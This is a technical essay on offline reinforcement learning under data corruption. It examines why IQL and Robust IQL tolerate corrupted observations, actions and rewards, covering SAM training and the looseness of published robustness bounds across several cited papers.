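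*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) reports some discrepancies when reproducing Robust IQL's original scores on the full datasets. It suggests, from a learning curve with corrupted actions, that the method may need more training to converge. Slow convergence is a known drawback of an absolute error, whose gradient is no larger when an estimate is far from its target than when it is close. The problem seems minor for corrupted next states, since the rerun with five seeds came close to the original scores after two million training steps instead of three million.

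Decision Transformer still did better than Robust IQL on Hopper with random corruption, scoring 65.2 to 51.5, but did worse on Walker2d. Decision Transformer never bootstraps, so a corrupted state cannot feed an error back into its training targets.

The test also omits a simpler defense, which is to repair the data before training. Most corrupted next states have an intact copy in the following record, so anyone who still has the transitions in their original order could compare the two and restore the true next state. This would not work if the recording itself were wrong.

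## Corrupted observations and input normalization

A corrupted observation gives IQL's policy, Q and V networks the same wrong input, because all three take the recorded state. A corrupted action trains the policy on a wrong label.

The rest of the record is still correct. Suppose a robot leaned forward and took a quick step to catch itself, but the altered record shows it standing upright. The policy then learns to take that step when the robot is upright. The critic's target r + γV(s') is correct, but the critic assigns it to the upright posture.

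### Why false inputs do not average out

Symmetric noise in the actions mostly cancels because the policy learns a mean of its labels. Noise in the states does not cancel in the same way, even if it averages zero. Suppose the right action always equals the robot's lean x, in standard deviations from upright, and the policy is a straight line, a = kx. The correct k is 1, but minimizing the squared error on noisy records gives

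k = variance of the true lean / variance of the recorded lean

Uniform noise of up to one standard deviation has a variance of 1/3. If it affects 30% of the records, the recorded lean has a variance of 1.1 and k is 0.91, so the robot corrects only 91% of each lean. At a corruption scale of 2, k falls to 0.71. More data does not help, because the largest recorded leans tend to be the ones that noise has exaggerated. The formula is a standard result about regression with noisy inputs, but applying it to IQL is an inference.

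A neural network is more flexible than a straight line and can fit false states separately if they lie far from the true ones. Hopper's states have 11 coordinates, so doubling the noise spreads the false states over a box with 2,048 times the volume, and fewer of them land near true states. This may be why doubling the scale did not hurt IQL on either task that Yang and colleagues tried. With random corruption, IQL's score went from 27.2 to 27.4 on Walker2d and from 52.0 to 69.7 on Hopper. With adversarial corruption, its score rose by about ten points on both tasks.

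The trained policy also runs on clean states, which are distributed differently from its training inputs. When Yang and colleagues varied the corruption rate on Walker2d, observation corruption was the hardest of the four kinds for Robust IQL, and they attribute this to the shift in distribution. The shift is small for a single coordinate, because corruption at a scale of 1 increases its spread by about 5%. It is larger for combinations of coordinates, as with corrupted next states.

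### Scores with false observations

These are the medium-replay scores with 30% of the observations altered at a scale of 1:

| Method | HalfCheetah, random | Walker2d, random | Hopper, random | HalfCheetah, adversarial | Walker2d, adversarial | Hopper, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 21.4 | 27.2 | 52.0 | 32.6 | 37.7 | 32.8 |
| Robust IQL | 27.3 | 28.4 | 62.4 | 35.7 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
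| Decision Transformer | 33.7 | 54.5 | 65.2 | 35.5 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| CQL | 9.0 | 19.4 | 42.8 | 5.0 | 61.8 | 78.0 |
| SQL | 4.1 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| EDAC | 2.1 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 36.2 |
| Behavior cloning | 33.4 | 9.6 | 21.5 | 34.5 | 12.7 | 21.6 |

IQL scored 52.0 on Hopper when random noise corrupted the observations, but only 1.3 when the same noise corrupted the next states. This difference fits the earlier account of bootstrapping. When only s is corrupted, the targets still use V at uncorrupted next states, and most of the states V trains on are also uncorrupted.

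Comparing IQL with behavior cloning helps show where the damage occurs, because behavior cloning's policy faces the same false inputs and the same shift at test time but has no critic. On the medium-expert datasets, random observation corruption lowered behavior cloning's score on HalfCheetah from 59.9 to 51.6 and did not lower it on Walker2d or Hopper. Under that corruption, IQL scored 71.1 on Walker2d and 23.2 on Hopper, compared with 106.2 and 52.7 for behavior cloning. The false states therefore seem to do most of their harm through the critic, although IQL's score on Hopper has a spread of 33.6 points. Both IQL and Robust IQL also scored below behavior cloning on HalfCheetah's replay data.

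The adversarial attack hurt IQL less than random noise did on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The attack picks a nearby state in which the recorded action looks bad, so the record pairs a bad-looking state with the outcome of a better one. An untested explanation is that this teaches the critic to overrate bad states, which would do little harm if a good policy rarely visits them.

Decision Transformer had the highest score on all three tasks with random corruption. Yang and colleagues credit this to the past states in its input. If 30% of states are corrupted, the current state and the two before it are all corrupted only 2.7% of the time. But on HalfCheetah, Decision Transformer did no better than behavior cloning, so the history may not help there. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* also credits Decision Transformer's supervised training, and found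 the model especially robust on small datasets.

With random corruption, Robust IQL scores only about six points higher than IQL on average, and in some cases it scores lower. When the scale of the random noise was doubled, Robust IQL scored 55.8 on Hopper, compared with 69.7 for IQL, but 50.3 on Walker2d, compared with 27.4 for IQL. With adversarial corruption on Hopper, CQL scored 78.0 and Robust IQL 50.8, but at a scale of 2, Robust IQL was ahead by 57.0 to 52.6.

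A later rerun casts more doubt on Robust IQL's gain under random corruption. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, retrained IQL and Robust IQL with three seeds. Under random corruption, Robust IQL scored five or six points higher than IQL on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but lower on Hopper, 44.1 to 58.4. Under adversarial corruption, it beat IQL on all three tasks, although its Walker2d score was 41.9, compared with 70.0 originally.

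### Rescaling the inputs

The component of Robust IQL that acts directly on the states is observation normalization. It shifts and rescales each coordinate:

normalized s = (s − μ) / σ

normalized s' = (s' − μ) / σ

The mean μ and variance σ² pool the states and next states of all N transitions:

μ = (1/2N) Σ (sᵢ + sᵢ')

σ² = (1/2N) Σ [(sᵢ − μ)² + (sᵢ' − μ)²]

Yang and colleagues pool the recorded states and next states to compute the normalization statistics because corruption can affect either copy of an observation independently. Pooling also reduces the effect of corrupted values on the standard deviation, σ. Random observation corruption at a scale of 1 raises the variance of the recorded states by 10% but the pooled variance by only 5%, which makes σ about 2.5% too large.

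The scale of a feature affects how strongly a network responds to it. Suppose a state consists of a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a velocity with a standard deviation of 10. A unit in the network's first layer multiplies each feature by a weight of 0.5 and adds the results. If noise shifts each feature by one standard deviation, the angle changes the sum by 0.05 and the velocity changes it by 5. After normalization, each changes the sum by 0.5.

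Any benefit of normalization must come from the training process, because normalization neither removes noise nor lets the network represent new functions. An error of one standard deviation is still one standard deviation afterward, and a network with raw inputs could compute the same function with different first-layer weights. Training can differ, however. For example, Adam, the optimizer that Yang and colleagues used, tends to change all weights by steps of similar size. With raw inputs, a step in the velocity's weight changes the output about 100 times as much as the same step in the angle's weight.

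Yang and colleagues found that normalization improved IQL in most of the settings they tried, on both the medium-replay and the medium-expert data. Removing it from Robust IQL lowered the average score on Walker2d and Hopper under all four kinds of corruption. They suggest that normalization probably keeps features with large values from unduly affecting the algorithm, but they did not test this. Normalization also helps when rewards or actions are corrupted and the recorded states are accurate, so it cannot work only by making corrupted states less harmful.

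Earlier work on clean data found less benefit from normalization. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced TD3+BC, which adds a behavior-cloning term and state normalization to an online algorithm. Removing normalization hurt TD3+BC less than removing any other component, though normalization still helped on many tasks. Adding it to two other offline methods, CQL and Fisher-BRC, made little difference, and it hurt performance on the Ant Maze tasks. The comparison is indirect because Fujimoto and Gu did not test IQL. Normalization may help IQL more than it helps other methods, whether or not the data is corrupted.

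### Training for flat minima

Xu and Chen changed IQL's training procedure rather than its inputs or losses. They suggest that corruption creates sharp minima in the value function's loss, meaning sets of weights where the loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly. In their account, a network at a sharp minimum is also sensitive to small changes in its inputs, so its value estimates are unreliable and the policy performs worse.

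Their remedy is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, developed for image classifiers. Instead of minimizing the loss L(w) at the weights w, SAM minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

minimize over w: max L(w + e), over all changes e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ

Suppose one minimum has a loss of 100d² at a distance d from its center, and another has a loss of 0.5 + d². Ordinary training prefers the first, where the loss reaches 0. At ρ = 0.1, the highest nearby loss is 1 for the first and 0.51 for the second, so SAM prefers the flatter minimum. Finding the exact maximum would be expensive, so each update approximates it in two steps:

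1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at w, and move to w + ρg/‖g‖. This is a step of length ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Compute the gradient at this new point, return to w, and use that gradient to update w.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) needs two gradient computations per update instead of one. Foret and colleagues found that it made classifiers about as robust to wrong labels as methods designed for that purpose, so it is a plausible candidate for training on corrupted data.

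Xu and Chen applied SAM only to V and trained Q and the policy as usual. They used the medium-replay datasets for the same three bodies, with 30% of the data corrupted. These are the scores with corrupted observations, without and with SAM:

| Method | Corruption | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Random | 21.0 → 33.3 | 24.7 → 31.8 | 58.4 → 73.2 |
| Robust IQL | Random | 26.0 → 33.7 | 30.5 → 30.9 | 44.1 → 53.2 |
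| IQL | Adversarial | 30.3 → 32.4 | 21.2 → 31.9 | 41.9 → 67.2 |
| Robust IQL | Adversarial | 38.5 → 35.9 | 41.9 → 50.1 | 49.1 → 65.3 |

Xu and Chen also tested a mixture of corrupted observations, actions and rewards. Across both tests, SAM improved IQL in all 12 settings, raising its average from 34.5 to 44.4 with random corruption and from 22.5 to 36.0 with adversarial corruption. Robust IQL's averages also rose, from 34.0 to 39.5 and from 38.2 to 40.1. Its score fell in 4 of its 12 settings, including a drop from 60.4 to 49.8 on Hopper with the adversarial mixture, although Xu and Chen describe its gains as consistent too.

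How much SAM improves IQL is uncertain. Nearly 80% of IQL's total gain with adversarial corruption came from Hopper, where one of the two improved scores has a spread of 28 points over three seeds. Xu and Chen also varied ρ between tasks, and in half the cases between random and adversarial corruption of the same task, while the original methods kept their published settings. If they chose ρ by the final scores, this would favor SAM. On HalfCheetah, however, SAM helped IQL at all four corruption rates they tried, from 20% to 50%, and at all four scales, from 0.25 to 2. But IQL with SAM scored only 33.3 on that task with random corruption, about the same as the 33.4 that Yang and colleagues reported for behavior cloning.

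### Whether the minima are sharp

The direct evidence for the hypothesis is a pair of plots for HalfCheetah with randomly corrupted observations. The plot for plain IQL has sharp peaks and valleys, and the plot for IQL with SAM is smoother. Both plots show the expected return for different weights of the policy network. Xu and Chen followed the method of *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022), which calls this a reward surface. But the hypothesis concerns the loss for different weights of V. A smoother reward surface shows that small changes to the policy's weights affect its return less, but the loss for V could still have a sharp minimum.

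Xu and Chen did not measure the sharpness of V's loss or plot IQL trained on clean data, so their plots cannot show that corruption made anything sharper. Measuring sharpness would need care, because *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) notes that rewriting a network's weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharper without changing the function the network computes. For example, in a network with ReLU units like IQL's, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output the same. Researchers have since developed measures that such rewriting does not affect.

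One of Xu and Chen's experiments also fits the hypothesis poorly. They applied SAM to different parts of Robust IQL on HalfCheetah with random observation corruption, where Robust IQL scored 26.0 without SAM. Averaged over four values of ρ, the score rose to 29.0 with SAM on V but fell to 23.0 with SAM on Q and 22.9 with SAM on the policy. Q and the policy receive the same false states as V, so if false states create harmful sharp minima, finding flatter minima should help Q and the policy too.

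Research on classifiers offers two other explanations for why SAM helps, neither of which depends on the network ending in a flat minimum. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, found that SAM's best accuracy with wrong labels comes in the middle of training, well before the network reaches a minimum. They trace most of the benefit in deep networks to SAM's effect on how the output responds to the weights. In a simple two-layer network, this effect keeps the last layer's weights and inputs small. Penalizing those quantities directly, without SAM, recovered much of the benefit. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) instead argues that SAM slows the memorization of wrong labels by reducing certain components of the gradient.

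*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that SAM can converge to a minimum that is not flat, even in simple convex problems, and that flat minima can generalize poorly.

Some evidence favors flatness in reinforcement learning. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) cites Lee and Yoon (2025), who found that policies with a flatter reward surface were more robust to uncertainty in actions, states and rewards. Their finding makes the smoother plot more relevant, but it does not show that corrupted data produces sharp minima in V. Training V with the direct penalties that Baek and colleagues used would be a useful test. If those penalties helped IQL as much as SAM does without making V's minimum flatter, flatness would not be needed to explain the gains.

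## Which part of IQL makes it robust

Two features of IQL could explain why it tolerates corrupted data. Its critic trains only on actions in the dataset, and its policy learns by weighted copying of those actions. Yang and colleagues call the second feature, a supervised way of training the policy, the key to IQL's robustness. They support this claim with an experiment and a theorem, but the experiment lacks a necessary control, and the theorem assumes that the critic has already learned the right values.

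### Removing one component at a time

Yang and colleagues trained four versions of IQL on Hopper and Walker2d data with all four kinds of corruption at once. They corrupted each item of a transition in a separately chosen 10% of the records, at a scale of 1, so about 34% of the records (1 − 0.9⁴) contained at least one corrupted item.

| Version | Value used in the critic's target | How the policy learns |
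|---|---|---|
| Standard IQL, τ = 0.7 | V(s'), leaning toward the better dataset actions | Weighted copying |
| IQL, τ = 0.5 | V(s'), the average over dataset actions | Weighted copying |
| No expectile | Q(s', π(s')), for the policy's own action | Weighted copying |
| Q-maximizing | V(s'), as in standard IQL | Moves toward the action with the highest Q |

The no-expectile version changes more than the expectile loss. It has no V, so its target uses the critic's value for whatever action the current policy outputs. The dataset may not contain that action, so this version also gives up in-sample learning. Its copying weights are exp(Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s))), with no β in the published formula. If the code follows the formula, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 2.7, compared with 20 in standard IQL at β = 3.

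Standard IQL outscored both the τ = 0.5 version and the no-expectile version. The Q-maximizing version scored nearly zero, far below behavior cloning. Yang and colleagues concluded that the expectile step improves performance but that supervised policy training is what makes IQL robust.

The τ = 0.5 result shows only that favoring the better actions helps. It is not evidence about in-sample learning, because that version also trains its critic only on dataset actions. The case for weighted copying depends mostly on the collapse of the Q-maximizing version.

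### The missing clean control

The Q-maximizing version trains its policy to maximize

E[Q(s, π(s))]

This objective does not keep the policy near the dataset, and IQL's critic has never trained on the unseen actions the policy may choose. In the example from the first section, a policy that maximizes Q would choose the unseen action that the critic wrongly values at 9, even though every record is correct.

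The Q-maximizing version might therefore score close to zero on clean data too. Its failure on corrupted data would then confirm what researchers already knew, that an offline policy needs some constraint that keeps it close to its data, and would reveal little about corruption. Yang and colleagues report this comparison only for corrupted data.

Research on clean data suggests that such a failure is likely. *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models* (2024) adds a behavior-cloning term to a method that otherwise optimizes its policy against a learned Q-function. According to the paper, this term is necessary to stop the policy from settling on actions with high Q-values far from the data, and no other term was needed to stabilize training. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced CQL, notes that standard Q-learning methods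 get worse with more training on a fixed dataset if nothing constrains the policy. On Hopper's expert data, even a method with a policy constraint eventually got worse with more training.

The comparison with those methods is only approximate because IQL's critic does not depend on the policy. The Q-maximizing version would therefore exploit existing errors without making them larger. It might keep some of its performance on clean data, especially if the dataset covers a wide range of actions.

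The closest existing test is Park and colleagues' clean-data comparison of ways to extract a policy from IQL's critic. Their main alternative to weighted copying maximizes

E[Q(s, π(s)) + α log π(a | s)]

The second term is behavior cloning, and α sets its strength. On D4RL's "medium" datasets, this objective scored 81 on Walker2d, compared with 73 for weighted copying, and the two were about equal on Hopper. Following the critic's gradient is therefore harmless on these tasks if a cloning term keeps the policy close to the data. But Park and colleagues never set α below 1 on either task, so these results don't test the Q-maximizing version, which corresponds to α = 0. They tried α = 0 on two datasets from exploratory agents, but those contain 10 million highly varied transitions, so a policy is less likely to find an action unlike any in the data.

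Park and colleagues also tried adjusting the actions of a finished IQL policy while it ran:

a ← a + η∇Q(s, a)

The adjustment moves each action a short way in the direction that raises Q fastest, with a step size η of 0.03 on Hopper and 0.1 on Walker2d. Across eight tasks, it often improved on plain IQL. IQL's critic can therefore be useful for adjusting actions close to the policy's own, but these results do not show that its values are reliable farther away.

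A better experiment would train IQL's critic on both clean and corrupted data, then extract policies with α ranging from large values down to 0. If α = 0 failed on both datasets, corruption would not be the cause of the collapse. If a moderate α did as well as weighted copying on corrupted data, staying near the data would be enough, and supervised copying would be just one way to do that.

### Other methods with the same features

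Comparing IQL with rival methods is a rougher test, since some of them share one or both of its features. The scores below are for Walker2d with randomly corrupted observations.

| Method | Critic trains only on dataset actions | Policy learns by weighted copying | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Yes | Yes | 27.2 |
| SQL | Yes | Yes | 0.6 |
| AWAC | No | Yes | – |
| CQL | No | No | 19.4 |
| EDAC | No | No | −0.2 |
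| Behavior cloning | No critic | All weights equal | 9.6 |

SQL has an in-sample critic and a supervised policy, but it scored only 0.6 and trailed IQL by a wide margin on the other two tasks. Those two features are therefore not enough to explain IQL's robustness.

SQL and IQL differ in how they compute V and in how they turn an advantage into a copying weight. SQL can give a recorded action a weight of exactly zero, while IQL's exponential weights are always positive. No experiment isolates either difference. The type of policy may also matter. Yang and colleagues gave IQL a deterministic policy, which generally did better on corrupted data than a Gaussian one. If SQL kept a Gaussian policy, that could explain some of the gap between them.

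CQL has neither of IQL's features. Its policy is trained to choose actions with high Q-values, as in the Q-maximizing version of IQL, and its critic evaluates unseen actions. Yet Yang and colleagues found that CQL nearly matched IQL when they corrupted all four items together, as they did when testing the four versions of IQL. A policy can evidently maximize Q on corrupted data without collapsing if the critic assigns low values to unseen actions. This makes it more likely that the Q-maximizing version failed because its critic did not do so. EDAC, which also lacks both features, beat IQL when the only corruption was random noise in the actions.

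In the same mixed tests, SQL, IQL's closest relative, worked reasonably well at a corruption rate of 10% but failed at 20%. The component-removal experiment used a rate of 10%, so it may have missed whatever allows IQL to tolerate more corruption than SQL.

AWAC provides the best available evidence for weighted copying, because it copies dataset actions with exponential weights but lacks an in-sample critic. Yang and colleagues did not report scores for AWAC, but their no-expectile version works in much the same way, and that version did not collapse as the Q-maximizing version did. AWAC was also the most robust of four methods under targeted reward poisoning, but that comparison did not include IQL, so we can't tell from it what an in-sample critic would have added.

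### How much the critic still matters

Weighted copying does limit what a bad critic can do because, as Park and colleagues point out, the learned actions always lie within the range spanned by the dataset's actions.

They also found that weighted copying makes poor use of a good critic. On a task that rewards a two-legged robot for running, with exploratory data, it scored 99 with IQL's critic, while the objective with a cloning term scored 191. Adding data for training the policy also tended to improve weighted copying more reliably than adding data for training the critic. If the policy gains little from an accurate critic, it may also lose little from an inaccurate one. The feature that lowers IQL's performance on clean data could then protect it on corrupted data, though no experiment has tested this directly.

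This protection has limits. Copying the dataset's actions with the wrong weights can be worse than copying them all equally, as happened when IQL collapsed on Hopper with corrupted next states.

Changing only the critic can also make IQL more robust. Using a Huber loss for Q helped with corrupted next states, and Xu and Chen's sharpness-aware training of V helped with corrupted observations. The policy still learned by weighted copying in both cases, so weighted copying cannot explain the improvement.

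The weighting rule matters as well. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* compared two rules on corrupted data, in agents that train offline and then continue learning online. One was IQL's usual exponential weight. The other came from *AlignIQL* (2024), an earlier paper by four of the same researchers, and gives each action the weight

exp(−η(Q(s, a) − V(s))²)

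This rule favors actions whose estimated value is close to V, whereas IQL's rule favors those with the highest estimates:

| Advantage | IQL's weight, β = 3 | AlignIQL's weight, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 |

AlignIQL's rule worked considerably better with corrupted observations, and IQL's worked better with the other kinds of corruption. This may be because a false observation pairs a state with an outcome that belongs to another state, which can produce a large false advantage. IQL's rule would train the policy to imitate that record strongly, while AlignIQL's would give it almost no weight. *AlignIQL* found that the choice of rule matters little on clean locomotion data, so the difference may well come from the corruption. However, both rules train the policy by supervised learning, so this comparison does not provide the missing control either.

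A recent result on online fine-tuning resembles Yang and colleagues' conclusion. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) studied IFQL, the descendant of IQL that chooses among actions sampled from a behavior model. IFQL still improved when an ordinary double-Q critic replaced the expectile critic, but collapsed when a Gaussian policy replaced the behavior model. However, the experiment did not involve corrupted data. An in-sample critic may also matter less in online fine-tuning than in purely offline training, because an agent that acts in the world can discover that its critic overrates an action.

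The evidence fits a narrower claim than the one Yang and colleagues make. An offline method must keep its policy from favoring overvalued actions. Weighted copying does this well, while CQL does it through its critic. Once a method has this protection, the critic's training losses and the weighting rule strongly affect how much corruption it tolerates.

### A bound on the damage

The theorem in Yang and colleagues' paper limits how much expected return IQL can lose by training on corrupted instead of clean data. It measures the corruption of each record i with two numbers:

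- ζᵢ is the largest error that the false reward or next state can cause in r + V(s'), for the worst possible function V. It covers reward and next-state corruption.
- ζ'ᵢ is the largest ratio between an action's probability in the corrupted dataset and its probability under the original behavior, whichever of the two is larger. It covers observation and action corruption.

If a state originally has two equally likely actions and corruption changes their shares to 80% and 20%, then ζ'ᵢ is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The total corruption over N records is

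ζ = Σ (2ζᵢ + log ζ'ᵢ)

The theorem also assumes that the data cover the policies that IQL tries to imitate. Each of these policies must visit every state-action pair at most M times as often as the pair appears in that policy's data, where M is the coverage constant. M can't be below 1, because both sets of frequencies add up to 1.

With R as the largest possible reward, the theorem states that

loss in return ≤ [√(2M) R/(1 − γ)²] (√e₁ + √e₂) + [2R/(1 − γ)²] √(Mζ/N)

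The terms e₁ and e₂ are ordinary imitation errors for the clean and the corrupted data, and they typically shrink as the dataset grows. The last term is the damage from corruption.

The proof has three steps:

1. Weighted copying on clean data imitates a target policy, which is the original behavior reweighted by exp(Q − V). (The theorem sets β = 1.) Corrupted data defines a different target. The total loss therefore splits into the error in imitating the clean target, the gap between the two targets, and the error in imitating the corrupted target.
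2. The difference in return between two policies is at most R/(1 − γ)² times the average distance between their action probabilities. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, bounds that distance by the square root of twice their KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The constant M then replaces an average over the states a policy visits with an average over the dataset.
3. At record i, corruption changes the action probabilities by a factor of at most ζ'ᵢ and the exponential weights by a factor of at most exp(ζᵢ). Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 can contribute the same factors again. The two targets therefore differ by a factor of at most (ζ'ᵢ)² exp(2ζᵢ). The logarithm turns these factors into a sum, and averaging over the records gives the term with √(ζ/N).

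For other values of β, 2ζᵢ becomes 2βζᵢ in the proof. At β = 0, IQL becomes behavior cloning, which doesn't use rewards or next states, and errors in them drop out of the bound. A larger β makes the policy depend more on the critic and the bound more sensitive to those errors.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Take γ = 0.99, the value in the experiments, with M = 1 as the most favorable case and ζ/N = 0.01. The corruption term is

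2R × 10,000 × √0.01 = 2,000R

No policy can have a value above R/(1 − γ) = 100R, so the bound permits a loss 20 times as large as the highest possible value. The bound falls below 100R only if ζ/N is less than 0.000025, which means a total ζ of less than 10 in a dataset of 400,000 transitions. Changing a single reward from 3 to −3 exceeds that limit because it adds 12 to ζ.

Theorems of this kind often have loose constants, but a bound can still be informative if it correctly shows which kinds of corruption do more harm. This bound does not do that for rewards. The table compares ζ/N with IQL's scores on Walker2d. It assumes that every true reward is 3 and that 30% of the rewards are false.

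| Reward corruption | ζ/N | IQL's score |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε = 1 | 3.6 | 73.5 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2 | 5.4 | 22.9 |
| Random, ε = 1 | 9.1 | 65.3 |
| Random, ε = 2 | 18.0 | 56.0 |

By this measure, both random attacks are worse than both adversarial ones, yet IQL scored lowest by far under an adversarial attack. This is because ζ sums the sizes of the errors and ignores their direction. IQL's critic averages over similar records, so errors can cancel unless they point in the same direction, in which case they add up.

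ζᵢ is an even cruder measure for next states. It takes the worst case over V, including a V that is 0 at the true next state and 100R at the false one. In an environment without randomness, moving a next state slightly therefore counts as much as moving it far. Yang and colleagues note that the heavy-tailed targets under next-state corruption make ζᵢ large and the theorem's bound very loose. IQL's collapse is consistent with a loose bound but can't be predicted from one.

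### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that IQL has the optimal V for the clean environment, even when it trains on corrupted data. Under this assumption, a corrupted reward or next state can distort only one target. In practice, the error also enters V, and bootstrapping spreads it to other targets, which probably contributes to IQL's collapse when next states are corrupted.

Yang and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that, with unlimited data and τ approaching 1, the critic's losses recover the best values the dataset supports, but their experiments used τ = 0.7. For heavy-tailed targets, they also rely on the Huber loss, which plain IQL does not have. Because of the assumption, no step of the proof depends on how the critic trains. The theorem would apply to any method that was given V and copied actions with exponential weights, so it cannot show whether IQL's robustness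 comes from in-sample learning or supervised policy training.

The corruption term disappears with more data only if the total corruption ζ grows more slowly than the dataset size N. Yang and colleagues call this a mild condition, but their own tests don't meet it. If a fixed 30% of records are false, collecting ten times as many records leaves ζ/N unchanged.

The action-probability ratios must be finite as well, which is a problem for robots with continuous actions. Almost every recorded state occurs only once, so in the dataset its recorded action has a probability of 1 and every other action has a probability of 0. If the original behavior could have produced any of those other actions, ζ'ᵢ and the bound are infinite, even when the data is uncorrupted. A false observation can also leave the ratio undefined, because the original behavior may have no defined action probabilities in a state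 that the robot could never reach.

The theorem is more meaningful for environments with few states and actions, where the dataset records every action many times in every state. For the robot tasks, it describes how weighted copying would respond to corruption if the critic were perfect, but it gives no usable guarantee.

### Guarantees for other algorithms

Other researchers have proved bounds for algorithms designed to resist corruption. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers an adversary who can change a fraction c of the transitions in any way. It studies linear environments, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. In the worst case, every algorithm falls short of the optimal policy by an amount proportional to dc, even if the adversary changes only rewards. In supervised learning,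 by contrast, the unavoidable error need not grow with the number of features.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm works backward from the end of an episode, estimating values with robust regression at each step. If the data does not cover the whole environment, the algorithm needs c as an input to set the penalty on uncertain values. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can adapt to an unknown c in this case. IQL does not take c as an input, but its bound doesn't contradict this result, because the bound compares IQL on corrupted data with IQL on clean data, while Zhang and colleagues compare their algorithm with the optimal policy.

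Yang and colleagues say that, ignoring other quantities, their result matches the √c error that Zhang and colleagues obtained. This assumes that ζ is at most cN, so that each false record adds no more than 1 to the total. But the reward flipped from 3 to −3 adds 12, and a false next state can add far more. One advantage of their definition is that it can describe a dataset in which every record is slightly wrong.

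*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proved an error bound that grows in proportion to the corruption. Its algorithm reweights records according to uncertainty. The algorithm requires the total corruption as an input, but the data has to cover only a single good policy. In linear environments, the corruption term matches the known lower bound. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) obtained a similar proportional bound for an algorithm that first learns a model of the environment, though it requires the data to cover the environment uniformly.

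Proportional growth in error is much better than square-root growth when there is little corruption. Ignoring constants, an average corruption of 0.01 per record gives an error of 0.01 with proportional growth and 0.1 with square-root growth. Dividing the corruption by 100 divides the error by 100 with proportional growth, but only by 10 with square-root growth.

In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) extended such guarantees to environments with more features than records, provided that only a few features matter. Their error grows with √c when the data covers one good policy, but reaching that rate requires a regression method too slow for large problems. Their faster method has a larger error. They also found that the usual backward value estimation may fail in this setting because its penalties for uncertainty become too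 large, and that an actor-critic algorithm avoids those penalties.

| Result | Algorithm | Coverage needed | Error from corruption grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | IQL with V already known | Both imitation targets | √(ζ/N) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Robust value estimation | Whole environment | c |
| Zhang and colleagues | Robust value estimation | One good policy | √c |
| Ye and colleagues | Uncertainty weighting | One good policy | Total corruption ÷ number of episodes |
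| *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* | Pessimistic learned model | Whole environment | Total corruption ÷ number of episodes |
| Tran and colleagues | Sparse actor-critic | One good policy | √c |

(The two rates for Zhang and colleagues come from a comparison by Tran and colleagues. That comparison lists the result of Ye and colleagues under full coverage, although their abstract assumes coverage of only one policy.)

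A stronger guarantee has not led to higher average scores on the robot tasks. Yang and colleagues tested UWMSG, which adds the uncertainty weighting of Ye and colleagues to MSG, on the medium-replay datasets. The weighting raised MSG's average from 17.0 to 34.0 with random corruption and from 13.7 to 20.0 with adversarial corruption. IQL, which has no comparable guarantee, averaged 43.6 and 33.1. UWMSG beat IQL on Hopper with random action noise, 82.0 to 76.3, but scored no more than 11.3 on any task with randomly corrupted observations. Yang and colleagues suspect that its explicit uncertainty estimates are still unstable. The proofs assume that an algorithm can compute such estimates reliably, which is much harder with neural networks than with a known set of linear features.

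## Robust IQL: quantile ensembles and the full algorithm

Plain IQL uses clipped double Q-learning, which accounts crudely for uncertainty by taking the smaller of two Q-estimates. The technique comes from online reinforcement learning, where it counters overestimated values. Yang and colleagues found that it also affects how IQL handles corrupted data. Robust IQL replaces it with an adjustable version.

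### One Q-function or two

When trained on corrupted Hopper and Walker2d data, a version of IQL with a single Q-function did clearly worse than standard IQL under most kinds of corruption, but better under next-state corruption.

The second Q-function helps because it sometimes disagrees with the first. Two networks with different initial weights tend to agree where many consistent records constrain them, and to differ where records are sparse or contradict each other. Corrupted records more often fall into the second group, so taking the minimum of the two estimates lowers their values more than those of intact records. This probably helps IQL in particular because its expectile loss gives more weight to high values, so overestimates do more harm than underestimates.

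The harm comes from bootstrapping. Suppose the two estimates for a record vary independently around the same mean, with a standard deviation of σ. If they follow a normal distribution, the smaller one is on average 0.56σ below the mean. V learns from this lowered estimate, and the targets for Q then use V. Ignoring the expectile's upward lean, the shortfall e in V settles where

e = γe + 0.56σ

which gives e = 56σ at γ = 0.99. A shortfall of this kind is tolerable if σ stays fixed, particularly if it is similar in every state and so cancels out of the advantage.

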